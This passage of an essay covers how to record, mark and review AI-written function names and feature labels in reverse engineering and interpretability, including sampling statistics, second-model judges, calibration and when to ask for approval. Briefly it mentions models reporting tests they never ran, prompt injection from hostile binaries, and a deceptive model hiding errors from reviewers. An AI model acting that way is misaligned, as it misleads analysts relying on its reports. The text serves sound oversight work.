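The evidence for a caller's annotation should also list any machine-written names the annotation relies on. The record for `receive_base64_message` would list `base64_decode`, which is unreviewed. If an analyst later finds that the table holds a private encoding, they can search for records that rely on `base64_decode` to find the callers they need to recheck. Without this list, correcting `base64_decode` would leave the mistakes based on that name in place.

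The surrounding software, rather than the model, should record which model it called, when it made each change and what the old name was, because it can do so more reliably. It can also attach the relevant entries from the log of tool calls. These entries matter most for the method field, since a model might report a test that it never ran, much as some weaker agents in Doria and colleagues' study invented claims in their reports.

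That leaves the evidence for the model to summarise and the review for a person to enter. In the analysis database, a comment at the top of the function could hold a short version:

```c
// Model-written name, unreviewed. Read code; did not run it.
// Table entry for 'Z' is 25; others not compared. Log: calls 2-5.
```

An analyst who reads `sub_401C80` sees the name `base64_decode` at the call, but not the comment, which is inside the called function. A short prefix solves this, because a call to `ai_base64_decode` would show that a model chose the name and that nobody has reviewed it. A reviewer who confirms the name removes the prefix, and the comment still records that a model chose the name.

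Teams could keep longer records in bookmarks, which are notes attached to an address. 13bm's server has tools to add, list and remove them, so a model could write a record in one session and find it in another. The records would need a consistent format, such as one field per line, for later tools to search them reliably.

The record should also remain readable after the analyst removes the plugin that wrote it. CKEditor, a text editor for web applications, uses a type called *AIOperationSource* to identify which AI feature, such as chat or translation, made a change. CKEditor defines this type outside its AI package so that revision history and change tracking can read the origin without depending on that package. The equivalent for reverse engineering would be a field in the analysis database that IDA or Ghidra could display without any assistant installed.

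### Clutter

If each function's record uses 60 tokens, the records for 300 functions add 18,000 tokens to the text a model has to read, almost a fifth of the 100,000-token window in Talos's trial. People would also have to scroll past hundreds of similar comments and might soon stop reading them.

ServiceNow's *Tracking AI-generated code* (2026) describes a lighter mark for the company's script editors. When a user accepts the model's suggestion, the editor draws a line beside the line numbers of the generated code. Users can turn tracking off, and the editor keeps the marks for six months by default.

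A mark in the margin is a good idea for a decompiler too, since it leaves the code unchanged. The time limit is less suitable, because readers may open an analysis database years after its creation, and an unreviewed guess doesn't become more accurate with age. The mark should disappear when somebody has reviewed the name, and the full record should remain available on request.

Software can also adjust the amount of detail to the reader. A person could see only a coloured margin until they ask for more. A model could receive the prefix with each name and call a tool for the full record before relying on a name. Variable names probably don't need separate records, because one record for the function can cover all the variables that the model renamed in the same call.

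### Marks lost on export

Names that a model writes in a database are often copied elsewhere. Ghidra, for example, can export decompiled code as C, which has no field for a symbol's source type, so the exported file shows a name's origin only if a prefix or comment records it. Exporters can also omit information by mistake. Ghidra 11.4.3 fixed its text and HTML exporters, which had left out the type of each reference, such as whether an instruction calls a function or reads data.

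Since version 12.0, Ghidra's function comparison window has also let analysts copy variable names, the names of called functions and data types directly from one program to another. The change history doesn't show whether source types or comments are copied too. An analyst who copies the name `base64_decode` to a similar function could leave behind the warning about the unchecked table entries, and the second program's table may be different.

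Importing names can make a guess look better supported. Suppose an analyst exports a list of names, including a model's guesses, and loads it into another database. If the import script gives every name the source type `IMPORTED`, the guesses rank above the results of automatic analysis and look the same as names from a real symbol table.

No mark survives every export, but two copies make a complete loss less likely. The prefix is part of the name, so almost any format preserves it. The full records can go in a separate file that identifies each function by its address and the program by its fingerprint. The fingerprint prevents someone from applying the records to a different build, where the same address may hold another function. Network catalogues also need a fingerprint, because neuron 62 in a retrained network may respond to something else.

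### Names that both a model and a person changed

Suppose an analyst changes the model's `base64_decode` to `b64_decode` because the team prefers short names, but doesn't check whether the function decodes Base64. ServiceNow's editor stops showing its mark on a line once somebody edits that line. The same rule here would make the model's guess look like the analyst's own conclusion.

*CustomerFieldAiSourceStatus*, from the customer-records software company Endear, handles edits better. It marks a value as written by an AI and still unchanged, entered manually, or written by an AI and later changed by a person. The third status records the mixed authorship, but not whether the person checked the facts or corrected a spelling mistake.

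A record can keep both by adding an entry for each change instead of overwriting the old one:

| Change | Author | Reason | Review status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub_401A30` to `base64_decode` | Model | Recognised the loop; checked one table entry | None |
| `base64_decode` to `b64_decode` | Analyst | House style | None |
| `b64_decode` to `custom_b64_decode` | Analyst | Compared all 64 entries and found a private alphabet | Checked by the analyst |

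The history also helps when a model replaces an analyst's carefully chosen name with a more general one, because the analyst's name would be hard to restore without a record of it. A server could refuse to overwrite a reviewed name unless the analyst explicitly allowed it.

The analysis database should record rejected names too. If the analyst had only restored the placeholder `sub_401A30`, a model in the next session would get an unnamed function with a familiar loop and might well name it `base64_decode` again. Endear provides a separate list of fields from which someone has cleared an AI-written value. A similar list in the analysis database would give a model the rejected name and the reason for rejecting it.

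## Reviewing annotations and deciding when to rely on them

The review field is "None" in both sample records above. A large program can have more machine-written names than anyone has time to check carefully, so analysts have to decide which annotations to review, how to review them, and what they can use the unreviewed ones for.

### Four forms of review

Suppose a model has named 400 functions, 60 of the names (15%) are wrong, and a careful person needs three minutes to check a name. The comparison of four forms of review below uses these invented numbers.

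| Form of review | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before writing | Wrong names, before anyone relies on them | Errors that follow a long run of good names | 20 hours |
| Sampling after a bulk run | A high overall error rate | Most of the individual errors | 3 hours for 60 names |
| A second model as judge | Many mismatches between the name and the code | Mistakes that both models make | About $2 to $35 |
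| Test against behaviour | Names that predict the wrong result | Behaviour that no test input reaches | Minutes to hours per function |

The same forms of review work for labels on network components. Testing such a label against behaviour means checking whether it holds on held-out inputs, which the annotator has not seen.

### How well people review suggestions

Approval helps only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one of their permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

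Anthropic used this study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. Dangerous commands were rare in their sessions, whereas someone who checks names with a 15% error rate is often reminded to pay attention.

Other studies found fewer failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

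In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The 7% figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst asked to approve `base64_decode` before reading the function has nothing to compare it with.

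*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no consistent effect. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A review tool for function names should therefore let an analyst reject a name and restore the placeholder with one key, without first thinking of a better name.

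Evidence from security work is also somewhat encouraging. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. On seven tickets, the assistant labelled the activity malicious in its draft, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one of these, the analyst caught a clear error by the assistant, which had treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference material as if it were on the computer. But a mistake that an analyst accepted would have looked like agreement, so these seven cases can't show how many mistakes got through.

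Help with reviewing can also shift reviewers' attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using model-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of all annotations is wrong, the probability that a random sample of 60 contains no error is

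(1 − p)⁶⁰

If 5% of the machine-written names were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 4.6% chance of containing no errors. An analyst who checks 60 names and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For other error-free samples, dividing 3 by the number of names checked gives the approximate upper limit, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 names.

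A single error in 60 raises the upper limit to about 7.7%. The analyst would need a sample of 93 to keep the limit below 5% with one error.

In the example with 400 names, a sample of 60 would contain about nine wrong ones. After three hours of checking, the analyst would know that the bulk run had gone badly and could change the prompt or restore the saved database.

The calculation is valid only if the reviewer recognises every wrong name. A reviewer who notices half of them and finds no errors in the sample can conclude only that the error rate is below about 10%.

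The analyst also has to sample the names at random, since the first 60 functions in a program may be unusually easy. A random sample can still hide a difference between groups of functions, such as the model's higher accuracy on known algorithms in Basque and colleagues' study. Separate samples for library-like and custom code would reveal it.

Sampling is a poor way to find one particular error. If one important function among 400 has a misleading name, a random sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including it.

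### What a second model adds

A second model can check every name, but it also makes mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 proposed changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
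|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviewers rarely rejected correct changes. Across all models and settings, they did so in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%.

Suppose a model reviewed the 400 names and accepted 45% of the wrong ones while rejecting 10% of the correct ones. It would reject 33 wrong names and 34 correct ones. Of the 333 names it accepted, 27 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 15% to about 8%. A person would have 67 rejected names to check, about half of them wrong. This is a substantial improvement for a few dollars, but it leaves too many errors for an analyst to treat accepted names as verified.

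These code changes were difficult to review because they had already passed tests, so names may be easier. Shen and colleagues also note that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have required more than the original request did. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review. The costs in the first table come from their average prices per review, about 9 cents for Opus and half a cent for Haiku.

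Another approach is to have two models name each function independently and accept the names on which they agree. Suppose both are right on 70% of functions, both give the same wrong name on 10%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%. They agree on 80% of the functions, and their agreement is right in

70 / 80 = 87.5%

of those cases. If each model is right on half of the disagreements, each has an accuracy of 80% by itself. Agreement then raises the analyst's confidence from 80% to only 87.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of functions and both wrong on 4%, so agreement would be right at least 94% of the time.

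Different models often make the same errors in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders also tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

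Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. A function has many more possible wrong names than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers, so two models are less likely to agree on a wrong name by chance. But both could easily choose the same plausible wrong name, such as `base64_decode` for a private encoding.

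A second model may miss the errors an analyst most needs to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which Claude found five textbook programming errors in every run. When the correct behaviour depended on knowledge from outside the code, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method, but in all five reviews Claude raised a question about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

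A judge that sees the first model's annotation may accept it without checking. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a program analyser and asked whether each function was vulnerable. Some notes falsely listed a safety check as present, and others falsely listed one as missing. In a test of seven models, notes that falsely listed a check as present lowered four models' detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy.

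The models' answers suggest a reason. A model usually responded to an alarming note by going to the relevant line and finding the check, but it more often repeated a reassuring note as fact and moved on. A function name such as `validate_length` could have the same effect as a reassuring note.

Telling the models to treat the notes as claims to verify did not reliably help. In an early test, that instruction raised one model's accuracy under false reassurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better, raising the same model's accuracy from 54% to 66% on a fresh test set. A second model gained six points, which was not statistically significant.

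An annotation tool could go further and hide the name the first model proposed. The second model would see the function with its placeholder name restored and propose its own, and a separate call would compare the two proposals.

### Tests that the annotator has not seen

Testing an annotation against behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the name, but it checks only the behaviour that the test inputs trigger. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a repair a "fake fix" if it passes the visible tests but leaves the security flaw in place. To detect fake fixes, they add hidden tests that try other ways to exploit the flaw. In a pilot with eight people, two of the 16 repairs made without AI help were fake fixes, compared with none of the 16 made with it. These numbers are too small to show whether AI help makes a difference.

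Hidden tests would also suit annotations. For `base64_decode`, a reviewer could pass in all 64 characters of the standard alphabet in order. The function should return a known sequence of 48 bytes, and any other result would reveal a shuffled table that testing only `Zm9v` might miss. For a feature's label, the reviewer could hold back texts that activate the feature weakly, along with similar texts that don't activate it.

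The test itself can be wrong. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes an agent that seemed to confirm a flaw by reading a password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made the agent read the file on its own machine. A control, such as repeating the test on a system known not to have the flaw, would have exposed the error.

### Whether stated confidence helps

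If a model's confidence were informative, analysts could review the least certain names first. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right about 70% of its names:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
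| 95% for every name | 0.27 | Misleading |
| 70% for every name | 0.21 | Gives the right error rate but doesn't show which names to check |
| 90% for correct names, 30% for wrong ones | 0.03 | Shows which names to check |

The model in the second row is well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration alone therefore doesn't help an analyst choose which names to review.

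Current models are often not even well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing.

Small models are a particular concern because analysts may run them locally to keep a program confidential. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of a model's next-token probabilities, which many local tools can report, better indicated whether an answer was right.

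A model may have better information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to that information. Adjusting the internal activity made the stated confidence more accurate, so later models may state their confidence more accurately.

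For now, analysts can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on answers they have already checked. Doria and colleagues did this for the model that graded their agents' reports, using reports that experts had also graded, and set a confidence threshold of 0.93. In a later check, 96.6% of the grades above the threshold were correct, compared with 94.5% of all grades. The improvement was small partly because the grader was already accurate.

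An analyst who has reviewed 60 names can group them by stated confidence and compare the error rates. If the names marked 95% are wrong as often as those marked 70%, the stated confidence won't help the analyst judge the remaining names.

### Fitting reliance to the use

Trust in an annotation should mean relying on it only as far as its evidence supports a particular use. An analyst can reasonably trust `base64_decode` as a hint about where to look but not as evidence in a report. Three common uses, from least to most demanding, are:

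| Use | What a wrong annotation can cause | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where to look next | Wasted time, or a skipped function | A mark showing that a model wrote it, and a rough error rate from a sample |
| Supporting a written finding | Somebody acts on a false statement | A person's check of the code or exemplars behind each annotation the finding relies on, and a test with a control where possible |
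| Supporting a claim that a program or network is safe | A danger that nobody looks for | The same checks for every relevant annotation, a search for counterexamples, an account of what has no annotation, and a measured rate of finding known dangers |

A safety claim needs more evidence because it covers every part of the program and every input. An analyst can show that a program runs commands from the network by finding one function that does so, but showing that it never does requires ruling out every function. A clean sample of 60 names is far too little evidence for that.

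The last requirement in the table matters because an agent's failure to find anything means little unless the agent usually finds what is there. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors, hidden code that gives an attacker access, into open-source servers and asked agents to find them. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later table of results, lists GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting with a detection rate of 46% and no false alarms.

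Suppose an analyst believes there is a 50% chance that a program contains a backdoor, and this agent reports none. The probability becomes

0.5 × 0.54 / (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1.00) ≈ 35%

The clean report is useful evidence, but it is far from enough to show that the program is safe. The researchers also deliberately left their backdoors fairly obvious, and real attackers may hide theirs better. Models released in the second half of 2026 may do better, but the table doesn't include any.

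These calculations cover ordinary mistakes. Text inside a hostile program can also mislead an assistant, and Hu and colleagues list this kind of prompt injection among the risks of using language models for reverse engineering. All four forms of review also assume that the labelling model is not trying to mislead its readers. A deceptive model could put its errors in the annotations that reviewers are least likely to question.

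### An invented backdoor and a real one

One false alarm in Grabowski and colleagues' study came from Gemini 3 Pro, which reported that a server ran the value of its `max-cache-ttl` option as a command. The source code checks that the value is a number and never executes it.

This mistake might waste a few minutes of an analyst's time if the analyst is only deciding where to look next. It can do more harm if the analyst treats the hint as a conclusion, as participants in Basque and colleagues' study did with invented buffer overflows. Before writing a finding, the analyst would follow the option's value through the code, or start the server on an isolated machine with a harmless command as the value. Either check would show that the backdoor does not exist.

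Such checks are essential because backdoors are rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 49% of the backdoors but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. If one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, scanning 1,000 programs would produce about 170 false alarms and have about an even chance of detecting the one backdoor.

The opposite error, judging malicious code to be normal, is harder to catch. The researchers added code to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to computers, so that it would run any command it received in a certain field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was probably a normal part of dnsmasq, without checking where the command came from.

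Suppose the model had also named the function `run_lease_script`. An analyst looking for suspicious functions would probably skip it. The function would then never appear in a finding, so no later check would catch the mistake.

The ranking therefore needs an exception. When deciding where to look next, an analyst needs little evidence to examine a function because of its name, but much more to ignore it for that reason, since skipping a function amounts to a small claim that it is safe. Before skipping this one, the analyst should at least find out who controls the command.

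The program's imports can help here, because they don't depend on the model's guesses. An analyst can list every function that calls `execl`, which starts other programs, and inspect them all regardless of their names.

### A feature labelled harmless

Suppose a team is checking a language model for dangerous behaviour before release. One feature has the machine-written label "polite customer-service phrases". The team randomly samples 60 texts that activate the feature, and the label fits all of them.

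This is good evidence that the feature usually responds to customer-service language, but up to about 5% of the activating texts could still be about something else. If the feature activates on 100,000 texts in the dataset, that could be nearly 5,000 texts.

The sample doesn't show what the feature causes, which may be quite different from what activates it, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example of business competition and war. Before calling the customer-service feature harmless, the team would need to amplify it, switch it off and examine how the model's answers change. They should also search for inputs that activate it but don't fit the label, including combinations with other features.

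Even then, they would have evidence about only one feature. A claim that the whole network is safe also has to cover features with poor labels and any behaviour that the features do not capture.

As with the dnsmasq function, the label can do harm at the earliest stage. If the team ranks features by how dangerous their labels sound, this one goes to the bottom of the list and may never get the tests that would reveal a problem. A better entry would be "activates on polite customer-service phrases; effect on output not tested". The team could also test a random selection of features from the bottom of the list.

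### Writing automatically or asking first

The strongest argument for letting an assistant write names without approval is that people don't carefully review hundreds of prompts, so a record of approvals overstates how much they checked. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger. If the assistant wrote names automatically, an analyst could save the 20 hours that 400 approvals would take and use them to check a random sample and the functions that matter.

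Renaming is also easier to undo than many other changes, provided the software has logged the old names. An analyst may be better able to judge a name later, when they are reading the function for a specific purpose and know more about the rest of the program.

The strongest argument for requiring approval is that restoring a function's old name doesn't undo what people and models have already concluded from the new one, including any names the model gave to the function's callers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar chain of errors in code review, in which one agent links a change to the wrong issue, another writes a misleading summary based on that link, and a third chooses reviewers with the wrong expertise.

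Analysts may also never correct wrong annotations later. The same paper cites a finding that developers readily accept AI suggestions at first but eventually keep only 52% of them. However, developers return to code that fails or needs changing, whereas a wrong function name never makes a program crash. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people also correct fewer errors when doing so takes effort. And if choosing a name helps an analyst understand a function, as Basque and colleagues suggest, a tool that writes names automatically gives the analyst less reason to choose one.

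The case for automatic writing is stronger for most names, because careful approval of all of them is unrealistic. The case for approval is stronger for the few on which much else depends. An assistant could therefore write most names automatically, with a visible mark and a log, and ask before it:

- names a function that many others call
- changes a function's type
- gives a harmless-sounding name to a function that runs commands, writes files or uses the network
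- replaces a name that a person has reviewed.

If this applied to 40 of the 400 functions, careful approval would take two hours instead of 20. The assistant should request review of the widely used functions before it names their callers, so that the reviewer can correct a wrong name before it affects other names.
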